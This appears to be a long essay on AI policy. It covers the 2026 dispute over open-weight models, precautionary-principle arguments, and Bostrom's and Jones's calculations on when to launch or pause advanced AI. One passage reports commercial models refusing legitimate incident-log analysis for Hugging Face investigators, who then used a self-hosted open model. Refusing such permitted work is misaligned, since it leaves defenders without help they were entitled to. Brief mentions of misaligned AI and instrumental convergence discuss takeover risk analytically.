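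The argument over openness became urgent in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open models. Jensen Huang shared it in his first post on X, according to Lichtenberg (2026). The signatories, who included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral, conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that openness is still worth it.

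### Inspection and repair

The signatories argue that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. Thieves can breach it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects. If the weights are public, outside researchers can test the model without asking permission and build safeguards for it. The signatories point to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, as evidence that code can be more secure when everyone can read it.

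Hugging Face had a practical reason to agree. While investigating the July break-in, its staff first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and did in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, the passwords and other credentials in the logs never left their systems.

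This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can restrict. It is weaker evidence for openness in general, because a provider could offer approved investigators a version with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

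The comparison with software is also imperfect. A company running faulty software has strong reason to install a fix because it is the likely victim, whereas someone who wants a model's help with an attack would rather keep the unrepaired copy, and nobody can take it away.

Weights also reveal less than source code, since they don't show what data the model learned from. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, therefore publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions too, so that other researchers can reproduce its work. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for this fuller openness.

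### Who gets to build

Training a leading model from scratch costs far more than most organisations can afford. With open weights, a hospital or a start-up can adapt an existing model, keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. In The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gives the examples of a laboratory adapting a model to study rare diseases and a start-up serving a language that the big providers ignore. Large companies are interested too. In its spring report on open source, Hugging Face (2026) counted verified accounts from more than 30% of the Fortune 500.

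This is the least disputed argument for openness. Amodei agrees that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He objects to releasing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, which most start-ups and hospitals don't need.

The benefit to poorer countries is less certain. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of global policy, describes separate obstacles to benefiting from a published model. People may be unable to afford to run it, lack the technical means to use it or speak a language it handles poorly. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a small university could download the model for free and still be unable to run it.

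### LeCun and the printing press

LeCun wants open models mainly because he fears that everything people read will come through a few AI systems. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that every AI assistant is biased in some way, so it would endanger democracy and cultural diversity if a handful of American and Chinese companies made them all. He argued that people need a variety of AI assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers.

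Most countries can't afford to build a leading language model alone, so LeCun wants them to build one together. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry for this purpose, and LeCun advises it. Each partner would train the model on its own books, archives and other data, and send the others only the resulting parameters. Every partner could then adapt the shared model to its own language and values. The project's first workshop, in Paris in May, drew participants from countries including India, Vietnam and Kazakhstan.

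LeCun regards security arguments for restricting access as a new form of censorship. At the UN, he compared them to limiting the use of the printing press in the 15th century. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, he said the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the press, which went on to bring mass literacy and the Enlightenment. In his post of 22 November, he likened Amodei's position to "the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic" to keep control of dogma. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes the post alongside Amodei's own position that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should pass safety tests.

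The comparison is fair as a warning that rulers can use safety as an excuse to control what people read. But a printing press only copies what somebody has written, whereas an AI agent can carry out tasks such as breaking into a computer network. LeCun told his UN audience that the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes are "very widely overstated", and his case against restrictions depends heavily on that claim. He doesn't oppose every precaution, though. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said at VivaTech, as TechCentral.ie reports.

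Openness also spreads power less than LeCun hopes, because nobody has to publish their best model. Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Even among open models, the 200 most popular on Hugging Face, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. Still, people who download an open model can modify it and keep it, which gives them more independence than a subscription does.

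### Steel, cars and permissionless innovation

Delangue wants governments to regulate what people do with AI, not the model weights. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote. He compares weights to steel because they are raw research output with no users. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet are like parts suppliers, and they can watch for abuse. Finished products are the cars, so a product such as a hiring tool should obey employment law whatever model it runs on. The Next Web notes that his company, Hugging Face, is in the business of distributing the weights he wants left unregulated.

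Crash tests work because carmakers are known companies that want to sell their cars legally. A criminal who runs a downloaded model in private offers no product for anyone to inspect. Model weights are also much closer to a finished product than steel is, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

Delangue's proposal belongs to an older tradition. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models. He thought society should deal with problems as they appear, unless somebody makes a compelling case beforehand that an invention will do serious harm. This nearly reverses the Wingspread statement, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Thierer's main reason is that rules designed to prevent the worst outcomes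 also prevent the best ones, a loss nobody notices because the inventions never exist.

In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applied this thinking to AI. Their *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* argued that precautionary rules would discourage people from developing and adopting AI, hurting economic growth, competitiveness and social progress. They proposed an "innovation principle" instead, under which governments encourage new technology because most of it is beneficial and carries little risk. Most AI systems then did one job each, so their mistakes were usually limited and correctable. The approach works much less well if a single mistake could be irreversible, though Thierer's exception for serious harm allows for that case.

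Dean Ball, who was also at Mercatus, came to a more cautious conclusion about frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that rules about uses can become burdensome and are not enough even when well designed. Ball thinks free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. Under his proposal, developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return courts would not hold them liable when customers misuse their models. He judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the risk they added, but warned that this could change with the next generation.

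### What faster progress could bring

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and to greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, every year of delay means a great deal of avoidable suffering and death. People who want faster progress can also cite results AI has already helped produce.

One is a possible treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu, Ren and colleagues tested a drug that Insilico Medicine had developed with AI. In the 12-week trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. In November 2026, Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal, reported that 35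 of 322 proteins designed by OpenAI's GPT-6 had attached to their targets in laboratory tests.

The economic gains are easiest to see in software. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent, and that OpenAI used one of its models to cut the cost of running its systems by 20%. Willison cites these figures to explain why people are taking the risks of automated AI research more seriously, so they support the case for slowing down as well as the case for speed.

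However, faster AI progress doesn't bring benefits at the same pace. The lung drug still needed larger trials, which take years no matter how quickly a computer finds the molecule. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption also applies, since a hospital that takes years to trust one model gains little from a better one every few months. Amodei thinks progress "will still seem fast" even if companies slow down.

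### Bostrom's surgery

The most detailed argument for speed comes from Bostrom, who takes the danger seriously and named the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how much risk people alive today should accept for their own sake. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette stay healthy, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

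His measure of value is the number of quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by how good they are) that existing people can expect. He leaves out future generations. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. This would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now beats never launching it when:

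(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

By this calculation, the risk only has to be below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, the limit would be about 33%, still far higher than Price would allow.

Most people who want restraint want a delay, so Bostrom also works out the best time to launch. A delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the initial risk is p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the risk after t years is p₀e⁻ʳᵗ. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is:

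t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the value in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. At 1% a year, waiting achieves too little, and at 90%, most of the safety gains come early. At 10%, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone, because after that existing people lose more expected years of life by waiting than they gain.

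In Bostrom's model, the best delay usually gets longer if people care less about the distant future or are averse to gambling with their lives, and it gets shorter if they expect a better life after launch. Most of the delays he finds are still under ten years. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed.

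In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming and objects that it ignores future generations and pays too little attention to what people actually want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom's surgery comparison avoids a weakness in Häggström's taxi story, in which the passengers had only five minutes to gain, but a surgeon still needs the patient's permission.

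Leaving out future people also makes a large difference to the conclusions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk. In a note above the online version, he warns that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

### When to slow down

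Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown once the easier problems are solved. A pause of a few months or years at that stage would therefore improve safety more than the same pause earlier.

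Bostrom also considers what developers should do if they don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. Their best policy is then to set no fixed launch date, but to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing its tests and wait if it keeps failing. A medical breakthrough would change the advice more. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would live to see the launch.

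Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could advance more abruptly afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He sees the fewest problems with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, though he notes leads are now only a few months. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors.

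The advice works only if developers can safely keep a very powerful system while they study it. The Hugging Face break-in and Christiano's worry about theft are reasons to doubt that they can.

### One claim without the other

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all develop increasingly capable models and keep the weights of their best ones private. More than 270 organisations, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, had signed the July letter by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that all three companies still depend on selling access to closed models. By signing, OpenAI and Google supported other developers' freedom to publish weights without committing to publish their own. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on every side has made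 the discussion shallow.

One can also support open models and want slower progress. Days after OpenAI signed the letter, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' petition on pacing AI development.

LeCun wants open models and opposes a slowdown, but he doesn't expect larger language models to reach human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that language models are not the future of AI. At the UN, he said that they mostly store and repeat knowledge, and can invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That understates what they achieved in mathematics during 2026. He is more convincing about the physical world, where, as he noted, there are still no domestic robots.

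If LeCun is right about the limits of today's language models, publishing their weights may be less dangerous than Amodei fears. But LeCun's company hopes to use world models to build a system that overcomes those limits, and his argument about language models would not justify publishing that system's weights.

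## Whether the precautionary principle gives usable advice

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong precaution because "it leads in no direction at all". In hard cases every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against risking serious harm forbids all of them. His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* is the best-known statement of this objection.

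The precautionary principle can forbid every option when both acting and not acting risk serious harm. In medicine, long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die waiting for a drug that turns out to work. Similarly, building a more capable frontier AI model might contribute to an existential catastrophe, but not building it might mean that people die of diseases it would have helped to cure, or that a less careful developer takes the lead. If the principle covers only new activities, it no longer forbids everything, but its defenders then have to explain why deaths from a new technology count and deaths from its absence don't.

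Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people apply it to some risks and overlook others, usually those that are harder to picture. In the debate over AI, that bias could work in either direction. Films have made an AI takeover easy to imagine, while nobody can identify the patients who will die because precaution delayed a drug. On the other hand, most people have known someone with cancer, and nobody has seen software wipe out a species.

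The objection has little force against weak precaution, which requires only cost-effective measures. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on whether anyone should build human-level AI, keeps the burden of proof on developers but denies that this amounts to a prohibition. In practice it would amount to one, for the same reason as under the Wingspread text, until developers could show that the risks are manageable.

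*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. This normally requires probabilities, and nobody has good ones for AI. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* makes an exception for cases like this, in which a catastrophe is possible and nobody can say how likely it is. Even Sunstein would then give extra weight to the worst outcome, while still considering the costs of the precautions.

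### When to plan for the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say exactly when that extra weight is reasonable. His *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from a rule called maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nobody could live by maximin all the time, since the worst outcome of crossing a street is death. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, defends it only when all of these conditions hold:

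- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The riskier options could end in something people can hardly accept.
- People care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The threats are realistic, not merely conceivable.

Frontier AI plainly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and it comes close to meeting the one about probabilities. Druzin and colleagues point out that most experts who warn of extinction don't call it likely; they say the risk is unclear, so nobody can discount it. The estimates quoted earlier range from 0.38% to about 50%, which is not much help to a regulator. (Someone who is confident of either doom or safety has no use for Gardiner's rule, because they think they know the odds.)

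The condition about gains is much more doubtful. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, and few people would say they care little about that. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives the best reply. If companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could go on using today's models, and researchers and businesses are nowhere near exhausting what those can do. A halt would therefore forgo only the extra benefit of stronger models. That benefit may be small for an office worker and enormous for a patient whose disease today's models can't help to cure. The loss also grows with the length of the halt, so Gardiner's condition is easier to meet for a delay of six months than for one of 20 years.

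Maximin also has trouble choosing between continuing and pausing AI development, because the worst outcome of each is extinction. During a pause, a pandemic or nuclear war might kill everyone when AI that wasn't built could have helped. If both possibilities count, the two options tie. Gardiner's condition about realistic threats is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on what "realistic" means.

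### Catastrophes that anyone can imagine

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Neil Manson considers a rule without such a condition, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The classic reply is that other gods are possible too, including one who punishes believers. Manson similarly objects that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe, so the rule would forbid the remedy as well.

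Defenders of precaution therefore need a standard of plausibility that admits misaligned AI but excludes fantasies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two people who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, proposes a strict one, under which anyone who forecasts catastrophe should set out the pathway to it and the assumptions behind the numbers. They find that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, with more modest remedies close at hand. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, although they accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with such tools.

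It is sensible to demand a detailed pathway to harm from somebody who quotes a precise probability. The demand is too strict as a condition for taking any precaution, because a detailed pathway is often the last thing people learn about a new danger. Irving fears that the basic questions about advanced AI will stay open until it is too late to act on the answers. A fairer test would require a mechanism that experts can examine and criticise, but not the full sequence of events. Instrumental convergence passes that test. Thorstad and Gallow have found serious gaps in it, but showing them takes pages of argument, while the idea of a punishing god can be dismissed in less than a page.

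### A remedy that passes its own test

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) contains the most direct answer to Sunstein. Steel treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm is, how much evidence there must be, and what precaution to take. A precaution passes his consistency test only if the completed rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it.

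If the harm is "serious damage to human health" and the evidence required is a plausible mechanism, the precautionary principle recommends pausing AI development, because a misaligned system could plausibly damage people's health. But it also recommends against pausing, because delaying new medicines could plausibly do the same. Sunstein's objection that the principle rules out every option is correct for this version. If the harm is instead human extinction, the principle can allow a pause, because delaying medicines doesn't lead to extinction.

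Critics could still look for a plausible route from a pause to extinction. The most obvious is that somebody else builds dangerous AI, either a secret military project or a careless rival who catches up. This is a strong objection to a pause by one company, but a weaker one to a pause that covers everyone, provided that inspectors can check it. Steel's test therefore gives different results for different kinds of pause, as a usable rule should.

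Steel also wants precautions to be proportionate, meaning that among those that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less burdensome. If outside testing and tighter security would prevent the catastrophe, nobody should ban anything. But nobody knows which measures would be enough. 80,000 Hours favors safety checkpoints, much like Amodei's capability thresholds, because the delay then lasts only as long as the problem does. But checkpoints depend on tests that aren't yet reliable, and they come too late to address Christiano's worry about theft. A ceiling on the computing power used in training takes effect earlier, but engineers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Even the least burdensome measure that would be enough may therefore be quite burdensome.

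### Saving the rule for ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues keep the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, but only when the harm could be ruinous and could spread through the whole system. Ruin is a loss from which a system can't recover, as when a gambler loses everything and can't rejoin the game. For local or recoverable harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They say the case against cigarettes was precautionary before it was proven, but that people could reasonably weigh it against other things.

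Taleb and his co-authors treat ruin differently partly because small risks add up, as in Häggström's example of 35 releases. If each exposure carries a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 10,000 independent exposures is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 50,000 is under 1%. Each exposure looks reasonable by itself, so people keep accepting another. They conclude that policymakers should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

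Their other reason is that ruin is permanent. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so they count permanent destruction as an infinite harm. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

Both arguments seem to apply to AI. Extinction is the standard example of ruin, and AI is about as connected as a technology can be, since thousands of companies may run copies of one model with the same flaw. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can study how a system is connected to tell whether harm would spread, without predicting the particular failure. This approach is almost the opposite of the Breakthrough authors' demand for a pathway. But showing that a failure would spread doesn't show that it would kill everyone.

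If extinction counts as an infinite harm, and continuing and pausing AI development both carry some chance of it, then both have infinite expected harm and the precautionary principle can't rank them. The natural fix is to choose the option with the smallest total chance of extinction. That gives usable advice, but it requires estimating probabilities, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary.

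The claim that ruin is nearly inevitable also assumes that the risk from each model stays at least roughly constant. Suppose the next frontier model carries a 1% risk and every later one carries half the risk of the one before. The total risk then stays below 2%, however many models developers build. The ruin argument is therefore decisive against a developer whose safety methods don't improve, but much weaker against one whose methods improve quickly enough.

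The category of ruin is also hard to apply. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops but not nuclear energy, because they consider the harm from nuclear accidents comparatively limited and well understood. Most plant scientists would disagree with them about the crops.

### One model or the whole series

None of these repairs settles what the precautionary principle should apply to when a risk builds up gradually. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, takes up this question in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, building on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the chance of one abrupt event, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as society becomes more fragile, until a shock triggers a collapse. The standard example is a financial crisis, in which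 banks slowly run down their reserves and nobody notices how weak the system has become.

Vredenburgh argues, following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, that precaution gives opposite advice depending on whether it is applied to one model or to a whole series. One slightly better model adds very little risk and brings real benefits, so the principle permits and may even require it, but the whole series adds a great deal of risk, so the principle recommends caution. Since the principle doesn't specify which to judge, politicians will choose, and their record on climate change makes her doubt that they will take the longer view. The problem also affects decisive risks, because each new model may add only slightly to the chance of a single abrupt disaster.

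Vredenburgh was responding to an article in which the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classified the ways humanity might survive AI. They agree with her about the politics but think an ideal decision-maker could avoid the trap. Such a person would see that each year of development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes it harder to stop, and would count that as part of the year's risk. The total risk would also cross the permitted level at some point, even if nobody could say exactly when, and the principle would then require a ban.

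The reply works in theory, but an official can't act on it without knowing when the threshold has been reached. An alternative is to set a limit in advance on the total risk from the whole series and count each model's risk toward it. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases within Aaronson's 2% would limit each release to about 0.06%. No existing test can measure a risk of extinction that precisely, so a regulator would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as whether a company can detect and contain a model's failures. For accumulative risks, Vredenburgh suggests something like central banks' stress tests, which check how well a whole system would withstand a shock.

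### What two years of delay would cost

The opposite approach is to accept Sunstein's invitation and count. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8.2 billion. Make the most generous assumption about AI, that it would end all of these deaths if it went well. A two-year delay then costs 120 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

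120 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

This calculation counts only people now alive, and it leans towards speed. Even so, a fairly small reduction in risk would justify a delay. If two more years of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 8%, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused.

A slightly more careful version also allows for the chance that AI kills the people it was supposed to save. Someone who dies during the delay loses only a chance of rescue. With an initial risk p, the reduction that breaks even is

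(1 − p) × 120 million ÷ (8.2 billion − 120 million).

At Irving's estimate of about 50%, this comes to 0.7 percentage points, so a two-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to 49.3%.

Low estimates, by contrast, limit how long a delay can be worthwhile, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. If the chance of extinction is only 0.38%, as in the study of superforecasters and other experts, eliminating it completely would save about 31 million lives on average. Roughly that many people die every six months, so on these assumptions no delay longer than six months could save more lives than it lost.

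Other assumptions change the figure for a two-year delay much more:

| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths | 1.5 percentage points |
| AI prevents one death in ten | 0.15 points |
| AI gives everyone ten more years of life | 0.3 points |
| AI ends all deaths, but there is a 5% chance that the pause never ends | 6.4 points |
| 10¹⁶ future people also count | About one millionth of a point |

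The row with ten more years uses Bostrom's assumption that people have 40 years left on average. A person who dies during the delay loses the ten extra years, while extinction takes an average of 50 years from each person. Simply counting deaths hides this difference by treating an 85-year-old who dies waiting and a 20-year-old who dies in an AI catastrophe as losing the same amount, which is right only if AI would have given both an unlimited future.

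Counting future people makes almost any delay that reduces the risk of extinction worthwhile, because they can still enjoy the benefits two years late but can't exist if humanity is extinct. Opponents of restraint should concentrate on the risk that a pause never ends. For people now alive, never getting a cure for ageing is nearly as bad as extinction in this calculation, so for each percentage point of chance that a pause becomes permanent, it must reduce extinction risk by almost one more point to be worthwhile.

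None of this shows how much risk a delay would remove. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when necessary. Restraint mostly gives the other two time to improve. If nobody improved the safety methods or the tests during a two-year delay, it would lead to as many deaths as a delay in which they did, but with very little benefit.

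### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones considers a related question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), but with income as the main benefit. He asks how long people should use AI if it brings both economic growth and a risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. People can switch AI off at any time, which stops both the growth and the danger, and they keep the living standards they have reached.

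Another year of AI offers 10% more consumption for a 1% chance of losing everything. This is worth taking only if a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones takes a year of life in a rich country to be worth about six times a person's annual consumption today. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last.

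| γ | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

So two people who agree on every fact about AI could still accept very different risks of extinction, one in three for one person and one in 50 for the other. The results are also very sensitive to the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so people should never switch AI on, whatever γ is.

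The rows differ because wealth can raise wellbeing more in some than in others. With γ at 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing is therefore 6 today and can never reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of no more than one in seven.

Jones gets very different answers when he assumes that AI also lengthens lives. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, so even cautious people will then accept much larger risks. This explains most of the difference between his cautious figures and Bostrom's willingness to tolerate a 97% risk. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing therefore has reason to take risks that someone who expects it mainly to make people richer has good reason to avoid. Neither the simple model nor the break-even calculation allows for the possibility that AI will raise incomes only a little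 and extend no lives.

In Jones's simple model, the danger from each year of growth is also fixed. If people could lower it by working on safety first, they would have another reason to wait.

### Starting again after a pause

A small chance that a pause never ends can outweigh everything else in these calculations, so it matters whether people could restart development. Katja Grace, who is known for large surveys of AI researchers, thinks the worry about a permanent pause borders on crazy (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She compares it to a person on fire not wanting anyone to put the fire out, in case they can never get warm again. Forever is a long time, she writes, and people are unlikely to forget about a technology as good as its supporters claim. She suspects that those who worry about this trust themselves to decide well but don't trust their successors to.

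Twenty days later, a writer posting as wolajacy (2026) argued the reverse in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. In wolajacy's view, AI progress comes from the steady fall in the cost of computing and the recent surge of investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum, and nervous investors would be slow to return. The result would probably be an "AI winter" in which only cheaper computing moved the field forward. Because wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, they see this as a reason not to stop at all.

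Grace has the better argument about permanence. AI went through winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and investors came back both times. The published research and today's models would survive a pause. If computing kept getting cheaper, as wolajacy expects, restarting would also take less investment each year.

But even a temporary pause could do great harm if it lasted long enough. At the present rate, 1.8 billion people would die over thirty years, more than a fifth of everyone now alive. If AI would have prevented those deaths, even a one-in-ten chance of a two-year pause stretching to 30 years would mean that the pause had to reduce risk by about two more percentage points to be worthwhile. In Grace's comparison with a fire, a person whose clothes are no longer burning can find a blanket within minutes, so the comparison doesn't account for a pause that lasts much longer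 than planned.

Some supporters of a pause also want it to last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally run for decades, during which people would either research problems such as alignment or "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Critics who fear a permanent halt therefore have some basis for that fear. Grace's prediction that people would restart is less reassuring if some of those in charge are working to prevent it.

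The design of a pause therefore matters as much as its length. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that a company could easily reverse. The company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if other companies didn't pause too. It would keep its team and its product revenue, so it would also keep much of the momentum that wolajacy fears losing. In 2026, OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security, which showed on a small scale that a company can restart. A worldwide treaty ban would be much harder to lift, and is partly meant to be.

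### Chalk for a doomed climber

The calculations so far assume that safety work makes people safer. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that it may do the opposite. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she will die instead of breaking an ankle.

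Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

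The conclusion is that people shouldn't provide safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false.

An optimist will deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that it will, because safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and because near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and later lapses would do more harm.

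Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a net would for the climber. They accept that this can help with ordinary harms, but they think the same human fallibility limits it and undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. They concede that a measure could be worth having if it both helped prevent failures and limited the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber hold on and also let her slow her fall, which could justify them even if she climbed higher.

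The most revealing reply concerns the word "first". They describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack would then be on the town. Total harm is what matters, so a small early disaster is preferable only if it replaces a large later one. They accept this about the terrorist but think AI may be different, because a small disaster might prompt people to prevent the larger ones.

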